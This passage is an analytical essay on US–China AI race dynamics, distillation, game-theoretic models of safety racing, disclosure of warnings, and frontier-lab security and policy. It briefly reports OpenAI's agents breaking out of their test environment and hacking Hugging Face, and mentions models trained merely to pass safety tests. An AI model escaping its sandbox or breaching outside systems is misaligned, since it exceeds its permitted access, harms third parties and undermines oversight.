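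IFP wants the extra time spent on managing the risks of AI systems that do AI research. Labs could move computing power from that research to safety work, and everyone else could fix vulnerable software and prepare for engineered viruses. Hacking shows most clearly why a few months matter. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April so that they could repair their software first. Their head start lasted about five months, until Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

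It is less clear whether labs would use a longer lead for their own safety work. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei said that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its AI safe. At that rate, the seven months gained by stopping distillation would leave less than two months for safety work.

A longer lead over China also doesn't change Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. An American lab that slows down alone still loses ground to the others. Amodei answers that one law can bind all the American companies, while nothing similar can bind both the US and China. Most of the safety benefit of a longer national lead therefore depends on whether Congress, or some agreement among the labs, gets them to work more slowly or carefully.

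### What the critics say

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes the paper's timeline, among other things, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper gives 2028. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies, so a lead of a year or two matters less than Anthropic thinks. Over decades, chip controls would also give China time and reason to build its own chip supply.

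Progress since May, including the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, makes the short timeline look more reasonable than it did to Ding. But faster research doesn't necessarily mean that armies and businesses will put new models to use sooner.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead is safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues. The passage he quotes is about adding more teams to a race in which none knows the others' capability, so it doesn't address the size of the lead. When teams know each other's capability, the same model supports Anthropic's view, because a bigger gap lets the leader be more careful. Stafford and colleagues' model would have supported Ding's doubt better, since in it a follower that is far behind and hostile may gamble on a crude version. Intelligence Rising also supports his doubt, because in quite a few games the runner-up attacked the front-runner to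 stop it from finishing.

His last objection is that harsher chip controls could make China less willing to work with the US on safety, especially if checking compliance with an agreement required monitoring devices on the chips themselves. Anthropic thinks China is more likely to cooperate when the US is far ahead, but neither side offers much evidence.

MiniMax's 24-hour switch to a new Claude model illustrates Arbel and Tokson's argument that racing ahead speeds up the followers. But a follower that speeds up doesn't necessarily catch up. If a new American model moves the frontier forward by six months and copying moves a Chinese lab forward by four, the lead grows by two months. The lead shrinks only if the follower gains more than the leader, which is most likely when a release reveals a new approach that followers can pursue with few chips. Arbel and Tokson think o1 was such a release,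 because it moved the competition from computing power to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. Their argument is stronger for breakthroughs of that kind than for progress from bigger training runs.

### Whether chips or knowledge hold followers back

When Anthropic published its paper, US export law covered the sale of advanced chips but not their remote use. The Financial Times had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models in South-East Asian data centres. IFP says the White House believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's best chips in Thailand.

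A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes part of this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

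Suppose Moonshot now releases a model every six months, each worth six months of progress at the frontier, and is eight months behind. If each release took a year but brought the same improvement, Moonshot would be 14 months behind after one year and 20 after two. The rule alone could then produce the kind of lead Anthropic wants, without reducing distillation.

That would suggest that computing power limits Moonshot more than knowledge does. American accounts describe Moonshot as one of the heaviest copiers, yet it apparently doesn't expect copying to make up for the lost chips. But the evidence is thin. The sources are anonymous, the government may grant some licences, and a slower schedule could bring bigger improvements per release. Moonshot might also copy more to save computing power.

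If the forecast is roughly right, a leaked technique helps a Chinese lab most when it saves chips, and less when using it takes a huge training run. The US could also keep a good part of its lead even if it never stopped distillation.

### China as a reason not to slow down

Americans who oppose regulating or pausing AI often point to China. Arbel and Tokson collect several examples, and ChinaTalk and Axios report two more.

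| When | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Dario Amodei | The argument that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down was "absolutely correct" |
| May 2025 | Senator Ted Cruz | The way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to regulate as Europe does |
| May 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | A pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." |
| January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" |
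| September 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | If China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" |

Arbel and Tokson write that the idea of a race can create "real pressure" or give labs "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. One way to tell whether someone who cites the race is under pressure or making an excuse is to ask whether they would accept a slowdown if the leaks stopped. Amodei probably would, since he wants a longer lead partly so he can use some of it for safety, and Anthropic's policy makes its promise to delay conditional on having a significant lead. A leak that brings China closer shortens the lead he says he would use this way.

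Leakage matters much less to the others' arguments. None of them mentioned copying in these statements, all of which would still apply if China did its own research and was 15 months behind. Cruz was also arguing against European-style regulation, which he might well oppose even without a Chinese rival. Bessent spoke days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so a big American advance didn't make him any more willing to slow down.

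Heavy copying by Chinese labs even weakens the case against a US pause. If distillation is the core of their strategy, as the US agencies say, a pause would leave them with fewer new models to learn from. They could still catch up with the last American release, but they would need their own research and many more chips to pull ahead, as Bessent fears they would.

Competition among American labs, which Jacob Coxon blamed when he left Anthropic, would also continue without any leaks to China.

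The new chip rule may show how much officials' opposition to a slowdown depends on China being close behind. If China falls well over a year behind and the same officials still reject any slowdown, China's closeness was probably never their main reason.

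## Judging leaks of progress news, warnings and safety methods

News that a rival is ahead does not make a lab more capable, so it affects safety only if it changes what the lab decides to do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leaked technique shrinks the gap between two teams, while leaked news changes only what the teams know about the gap.

### When rivals learn how close they are

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to that model. Two states each have a capability, and each gives up some performance for safety. The state with the better performance *k* is more likely to win, but it can lose:

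Chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Here *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is 6, a performance advantage of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning. If *m* is extremely large, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

Suppose each state at first knows only its own capability, and then both capabilities become public. If the gap is large, both states cut safety less, because the leader feels secure and the follower would gain little by cutting it. If the gap is small, each can greatly improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, so both do. Solving the model with a decisiveness of 6 and an enmity of 0.9 shows how much the size of the gap affects safety once it is public.

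| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 25% |

If each state's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1.44, the average chance of disaster is about 44%. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that at this level of decisiveness, public knowledge and secrecy are about equally dangerous on average. Public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is higher, because a tiny advantage wins the race and evenly matched rivals give up nearly all their safety. It is safer when decisiveness is lower, because cutting safety barely improves a state's chances of winning, even in a close race.

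Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI labs. If total safety takes ten months, the decisiveness in Gan's example converts to only 0.75 on this scale. At that level, even evenly matched rivals would choose total safety in this model, so news would do no harm. Today's labs hardly behave that way, which shows that using numbers from one race model in another is risky.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races, which match the results only in part. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race. The United States, which had not been hurrying, launched a satellite four months later, after a failed attempt in December. The missile race of the same years shows the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was far behind. By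 1961 it had learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. It still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, even though it knew it was far ahead.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

In that model, each side chooses its safety level once. Real labs can watch each other and respond, which gives them another reason to want news. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Firms can race at top speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

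Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own development at top speed raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant *h* a year whenever the leading firm is beyond the safe level. Then

- both firms can keep pacing if *h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and
- both firms can keep racing if *h* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α*.

With invented values of 40% a year for *α*, 20% for *β* and a half for *g*, the limits are 10% and 20%. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year, compared with 10% if both pace. Racing together is worth the danger only if the risk is below 10%. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 20 percentage points of growth, so it will do so only if the risk is above 20%. If the risk is between 10% and 20%, either outcome can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects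 the other to.

Restraint then depends on each firm being able to see whether its rival is also holding back. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. The table uses the same numbers and a discount rate of 25% a year.

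| Risk of disaster while ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | None |
| 11% a year | 8 months |
| 12% a year | 17 months |
| 15% a year | About 4 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any lag |

AI labs probably grow much faster than this. If every rate were four times as high, a risk of 44% a year would be compatible with a lag of only two months, and labs sometimes keep finished models private for longer than that. Racing can also last at any level of risk whenever there is a lag, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

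The two models seem to have opposite implications for closely matched American labs. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that labs which learn they are level will cut safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's suggests that seeing each other's progress helps them slow down. They differ partly because the first deals with a single leak and the second with continuing observation. A rumour that a rival has caught up gives a lab a reason to hurry, but regular, reliable reports would also show when the rival slows down, so the lab could slow down too.

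Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the labs could provide such reports. The evaluators would need to reveal how capable the internal models are, but not how the labs made them. That would disclose much less than publishing findings instantly, which slows the race in Gan's model.

### Warnings that spur a rival

A safety warning is also news of progress, because labs usually find dangerous capabilities in advanced systems. In Ding's model, a public warning helps defenders, but a rival may speed up if it thinks the lab that issued the warning has made an advance worth pursuing.

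The outcome depends on five quantities. Here they have invented values:

- *q* = 0.6 is the share of labs with such evidence that are advanced.
- *u* = 0.4 is how likely the rival must think it is that the lab is advanced before speeding up pays.
- *K*_H = 2 is what an advanced lab loses if the rival speeds up.
- *K*_L = 1 is what a less advanced lab loses.
- *b* = 1 is what a lab gains from the warning, before the cost of preparing it.

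If every lab with evidence gave a warning, 60% of warnings would come from advanced labs and the rival would always speed up. No lab would then gain from warning anyone. The rival therefore speeds up only some of the time, with a probability of *b* divided by this threshold:

*K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L) / (*q* − *u*) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

The rival speeds up after 1/2.8, or about 36%, of warnings. An advanced lab expects to lose 0.71 from this, which leaves 0.29 to offset the effort of preparing the warning. A less advanced lab has 0.64 left. If the effort required is evenly distributed, advanced labs with evidence warn less than half as often as less advanced labs with evidence. That lowers the advanced labs' share of warnings to exactly 40%, so the rival has no reason to speed up more or less often.

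With these numbers, all labs could also stay silent because each expects any warning to make its rival speed up. Ding thinks this outcome is fragile because a less advanced lab has the most to gain from giving a warning. The rival should therefore conclude that a warning came from such a lab and keep to its usual pace.

In the model, voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident, as long as the lab's only reward for warning is protection from an accident that would hurt it too. Because preparing a warning takes resources and may cause the lab to lose ground to its rival, the lab will send one only if the fixes remove more risk than the rival's expected response adds. In the example, the fixes remove at least as much risk as acceleration would add if it happened, so a 36% chance of acceleration cancels at most 36% of the benefit.

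Outside rewards can break this link, because a lab may warn for the reward even when the warning makes an accident more likely. In Ding's own example, which uses different numbers, a fix removes three percentage points of risk and acceleration adds four. A warning then does more harm than good if the rival's chance of speeding up exceeds 75%.

| Reward for warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
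|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 (the best amount) | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

The changes are small because most projects never find such evidence. Without a reward, a lab warns too rarely because it ignores the harm an accident would do to others, so a modest reward helps. The confidential channel helps much more because it lets advanced labs tell defenders about a danger without telling the rival, and more labs of both kinds then report what they find.

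The safety guarantee also assumes that the lab shares fully in the harm its rival's acceleration could cause. If most of that harm would fall on outsiders, the lab might give a warning that protects its own customers but increases the risk to everyone else.

### What Claude Mythos Preview told competitors

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and limited it to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. At the time, the company warned that the model might be capable of powering cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

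Rivals learned more from the announcement than they would from a warning in Ding's model, because it also summarised the AI model's benchmark results, which showed Anthropic's progress. The partners included Google, one of Anthropic's closest competitors. Anthropic kept the details of unpatched weaknesses private.

OpenAI announced its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week later. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that it appeared to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. But it was a version of an existing model, and the access programme OpenAI expanded at the same time dated from February. Mythos may have affected when OpenAI made the announcement, but as Ding notes, we can't tell from public records whether it changed OpenAI's release schedule. Giving defenders better tools is also quite different from rushing out a more dangerous model.

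Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He competes with Anthropic, but his remark matters for Ding's result. If a warning attracts customers or investors, the publicity works like a subsidy, and the lab's willingness to warn no longer proves that the warning reduces risk. The case for the Mythos warning therefore has to depend on what the partners fixed during their head start.

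### What a rumour did at OpenAI

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows much more clearly that news can make a lab act. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and carries a million-dollar prize.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1, researchers there heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 AI agents had solved the Euler problem, a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, and they solved it on September 5, about 88 hours after the effort began. The group that found the proof had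 around 10,000 agents running at once.

The rumour was partly wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, but they had not solved Navier–Stokes. The false belief that a rival had finished was enough to start a very large effort within a day.

More than news of progress may have leaked. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins and says OpenAI denied all the allegations. According to the article, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to "forcing", the use of an outside force, after learning of the pair's work. If so, OpenAI received a valuable hint about where to look. OpenAI says it gave different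 groups of agents every version of the problem, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped train its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider concern of whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools for unpublished work.

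The new model had been in training since August 28 and was already doing extremely well on mathematics, so OpenAI would probably have tried it on famous problems soon anyway. The rumour may have brought the attempt forward by only days or weeks. There is also no sign that OpenAI gave up any safety work to respond. It says it used the same monitoring and isolation as in its other frontier evaluations. The episode is therefore good evidence that a lab can quickly redirect its computing power in response to a rumour, but not that rumours make a lab less careful.

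### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's November assessment of Anthropic came close to the kind of report that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms the missing evidence that mattered to those conclusions.

The same access let METR check Anthropic's account of its risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review made this disagreement public without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

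The arrangement is a reasonable compromise, though readers have to take a good deal on trust. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and other experts can't examine it to offer their own. Redacting the methods limits what rivals can copy, but the published conclusion may still lead them to hurry. A lab that learns that AI is probably responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace has a stronger reason to use its own models for research, even if it doesn't know how Anthropic did it.

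A single assessment of one lab also can't support mutual restraint. Anthropic would need similar reports on OpenAI and Google, with no more time between reports than a lab would need to build a worrying secret lead. At the pace METR estimates, an annual report would come much too late.

### Letting safety methods spread

The usual worry about leakage mostly disappears when a safety method leaks. A catastrophe at a rival's lab could also harm the lab that invented the method, so that lab gains if the rival becomes safer. But the inventing lab funds the research while others share the benefits, so labs may do too little of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related problem in races where the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer.

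Labs can publish safety methods or exchange them privately. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot in which they tested each other's models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public, which makes it hard to judge whether it spreads anything important.

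The forum is also a poor place to report a danger that reveals a lab's progress. In Ding's model, a confidential channel helps because the rival can't see the report, but the forum's members are the rivals. A government agency or the maker of the vulnerable software would be a safer recipient. The forum does suit methods that make any model easier to control, because the purpose of sharing those is to get them to rivals.

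Competition law may discourage some of this. Felstead writes that agreements to restrict output and exchanges of commercially sensitive information could both raise antitrust problems. A shared test for dangerous behaviour seems fairly easy to defend. A joint pause looks much more like an agreement to restrict output, and telling competitors about research schedules could give them sensitive information. Until 2024, US antitrust agencies had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of collaboration between competitors. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead argues that labs may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear an investigation.

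This makes it harder for labs to exchange the progress news they would need for mutual restraint. An independent evaluator could help by publishing a general measure of each lab's capability, so that labs don't have to share detailed plans. But an agreement among the labs to slow down based on those measurements could still raise antitrust concerns.

### Whether cheaper safety makes labs go faster

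Some people worry that labs will use better safety methods to move faster instead of making their models safer. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader saves time only if it already had time for total safety, and then it can go faster without adding risk. Otherwise, all the saving goes into safety. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.8, a leader two months ahead spent two and a half months on safety. If a shared method cuts the time for total safety from ten months to five, the leader still spends two and a half months, but its safety level doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

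In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress also makes restraint easier to sustain. If shared methods raise *g* from a half to three quarters in the earlier example, the limits fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%. At a risk of 12% a year, firms that can see each other's progress could then no longer keep racing. Firms that pace themselves would develop 50% faster, as feared, but in this model the extra speed isn't dangerous because they would still stay within what safety knowledge can handle.

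Both results assume that labs know how well a method works. If a method only makes a model look safe, for example by training it to pass a test, labs could move faster while the real danger grows. Spreading the method would then lead several labs to make the same mistake.

A safety method can also make models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human intentions. The method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it later helped turn language models into useful commercial products such as ChatGPT. A leak of such a method should count partly as a leak of an ordinary training technique, because it can help the follower catch up as well as make its model safer.

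## Judging whether leakage leads labs to invest in security

A lab that fears leaks may spend more on protecting its models. That could make everyone safer, because the same protection keeps a dangerous model away from criminals. How much the lab spends depends on how much of the damage from a theft would fall on the lab itself.

### Why labs are likely to spend too little

A lab that cares only about profit spends on security until one more dollar would reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. Suppose a theft of its model weights would cost the lab $1.2 billion in lost business and would cost other people $3.6 billion, for example through cyberattacks by criminals who run the stolen model. Without extra security, the chance of theft is 40% a year, and every $50 million spent halves that chance.

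| Yearly spending on security | Chance of theft | What the last $50 million saves the lab | What it saves everyone, including the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | $240 million | $960 million |
| $100 million | 10% | $120 million | $480 million |
| $150 million | 5% | $60 million | $240 million |
| $200 million | 2.5% | $30 million | $120 million |
| $250 million | 1.25% | $15 million | $60 million |
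| $300 million | 0.6% | $7.5 million | $30 million |

The lab stops spending on security at $150 million because the next $50 million would save it only $30 million. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend $250 million. These numbers are invented, but RAND (2024), an American research organisation, worried about the same gap. It thought protecting the weights of future models could take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

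More leakage can even lead a lab to spend less on security. Suppose rivals can already learn much of what they want through distillation and hiring, so a theft of the weights would cost the lab only $600 million. The lab then stops at $100 million of security spending, and the chance of theft doubles to 10%. Criminals can't hire the lab's researchers, so stolen weights are as useful to them as before.

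A thief also needs to succeed at only one lab. If three labs have equally dangerous models and each accepts a 5% chance of theft, the chance that at least one loses its weights within a year is about 14%. That falls to 11% if one lab spends the extra $100 million, and to under 4% if all three do. Google DeepMind similarly warns in its safety framework that one company's security is worth much less to society if the rest of the field doesn't match it.

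### How a close race changes the calculation

Good security takes time as well as money. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, Michael Dalton, a security researcher at OpenAI, said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security" (Axios, *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, 2026).

Suppose a set of controls slows a lab's research by 5%, so the lab loses 0.6 months of progress a year. The controls also lower the yearly chance of theft by ten percentage points, and a theft would eliminate the lab's whole lead.

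| Lead | Lead lost to slower research | Lead saved on average by preventing theft | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.6 months | 0.2 months | −0.4 months |
| 6 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months | None |
| 12 months | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | +0.6 months |

The leading American labs are at most a few months apart, so by this reasoning none of them would adopt such controls alone. The problem is worse because American competitors gain when the controls slow a lab down, even though a foreign state is probably more likely than they are to break in.

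A rule binding all the American labs would not change their order. They would still lose 0.6 months against Chinese labs, but IFP estimates their lead over those labs at about eight months, so the controls would save 0.8 months on average. The case for a common rule is therefore stronger than the case for any one lab acting alone, though only slightly in this example.

Labs don't always follow this logic, as Anthropic's six-week delay in November showed.

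### RAND's five security levels

Most people now use the AI security scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and in government. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

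RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than ideas. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a lab can watch for unusually large transfers, and most staff can use a model without being able to copy it. By contrast, an engineer can remember a model's design and take that knowledge outside the lab.

In July 2026 a second RAND team extended the scale to training techniques in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The report lists 44 ways techniques can leak, including casual conversations, conference talks and screens visible to visitors. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it.

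| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | What protecting techniques at this level involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice, with little burden on staff |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Classified data, separate networks and a programme to detect disloyal staff |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel and communication |
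| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stricter versions of the same measures, probably with government help |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier labs could start on the first three levels now. The top two would change how a lab works, and some of the measures may be impossible without government help. Buildings, vetting and supply chains take years to arrange, so a lab that may need level 5 has to start planning years ahead. A given level also gets harder to maintain as AI improves. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources.

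### What labs promise and what they have reached

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and covers how they protect model weights. The details vary between policies. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended roughly RAND's security level 2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it.

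Anthropic put a higher security standard into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant mainly to protect against criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. One of its controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. But a lab can also meet a security commitment by narrowing it. Days before the release, Anthropic changed the standard so that it no longer covered insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

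Outsiders can only roughly estimate how secure labs are. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at about level 3, which would stop most criminals but not a determined state. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that the companies don't state their levels publicly. If that estimate is right, the leading labs may already be near the point where further protection starts to slow research noticeably.

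The policies are weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against practices from fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear power, and the median company scored 18%. Most could improve a great deal by copying their peers, since a company that matched the best practice among them on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores cover all kinds of safety commitments, not only security, and they are based on written policies rather than on what companies do.

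The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed but recommends replacing its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Without numbers, outsiders cannot easily tell when a model has become dangerous enough to require the next level of security.

### What labs did after known breaches

OpenAI is the best example of a lab that tightened security after it thought a rival had copied its work. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up a security overhaul after DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. OpenAI let fewer people see new algorithms, kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, added fingerprint checks and blocked outgoing connections by default. Little of this would stop distillation, which needs only the answers OpenAI's products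 give customers, so the suspected copying seems to have made OpenAI more worried about theft in general.

In 2023 a larger intrusion had a less visible effect. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, according to The New York Times, which reported the breach more than a year later. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company announced it. The group got in through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. There is no public measure of how much more either lab then spent on security.

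The clearest measurable response followed an accident rather than a leak to a rival. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI stopped some aspects of training and announced new security protocols after its agents hacked Hugging Face. A full two-week stop would use up about a quarter of a lab's two-month lead over its nearest rival.

Visible harm, public attention and possible lawsuits gave OpenAI reasons to act. A lab that loses a training technique without noticing has none of these reasons. West Germany's weak response to the Stasi's thefts fits this pattern.

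### What the US government has asked for

If labs spend too little on security because others bear most of the harm, a government can require more of it, pay for some of it, or make labs liable for the damage. The US has mostly asked for voluntary help.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". But the order doesn't require any lab to protect its weights. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which could cover an AI-assisted theft of weights but not an employee who simply copies files.

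The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which labs can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, an almost identical draft that Trump had declined to sign allowed 90 days. The access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk" and intellectual-property requirements. These requirements appear to govern access during the review, to keep it from becoming a new source of leaks. They don't oblige a lab to screen its own staff at other times.

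This protection matters because officials would hold valuable information from several labs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also describes a separate presidential memorandum of June 5, which tells defence and intelligence agencies to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI. That help could reduce the cost of strong security for labs.

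A White House official said the framework was ready by its August deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration wouldn't reveal what it says. Nolan (2026) pieced together some of its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Models under review reportedly stay in high-security environments that log all access, and even the lab's own employees have limited use of them. Open-weight models seem to be exempt.

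The government has also used compulsion. Forlini (2026) reports that in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before they returned. After this, a lab may feel some pressure to agree even to a voluntary request.

To prevent theft, IFP recommends that defence and intelligence agencies agree on security guidelines for model weights with the government's AI testing centre, then build a prototype in a government facility. If the public pays to work out how to make level 5 security work, each lab has to spend less of its own money.

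### What the White House accord leaves out

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of five AI labs and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. The labs were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its terms. Each company promises four layers of controls:

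1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

None of the four layers mentions theft, model weights or disloyal employees. They treat cybersecurity only as a danger that models pose to others, and require companies to make sure their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this concern to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. An auditor could also look at protection against theft, but a company could satisfy the terms without it.

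The accord creates no new legal requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, so they could add theft to them later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Gan doubts that audits alone would do much to reduce racing. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The gain is limited because the labs respond by also moving more computing power into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety share lowers the chance to 4%.

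### What secrecy costs safety

Compartmentalisation leaves fewer people who could leak a secret, but also fewer who could notice that something is wrong. Suppose each person with full knowledge of a project has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year and a 2% chance of spotting and reporting a danger that everyone else has missed.

| People with full knowledge | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone reports the danger |
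|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 98% |
| 20 | 10% | 33% |

A lab can do better than this by choosing the 20 people carefully and including some whose job is to look for dangers. But it can't always know in advance who will see the problem. Anthropic's new minimum of 200 readers for its full risk reports is large enough to preserve much of this benefit, if the readers come from different parts of the company.

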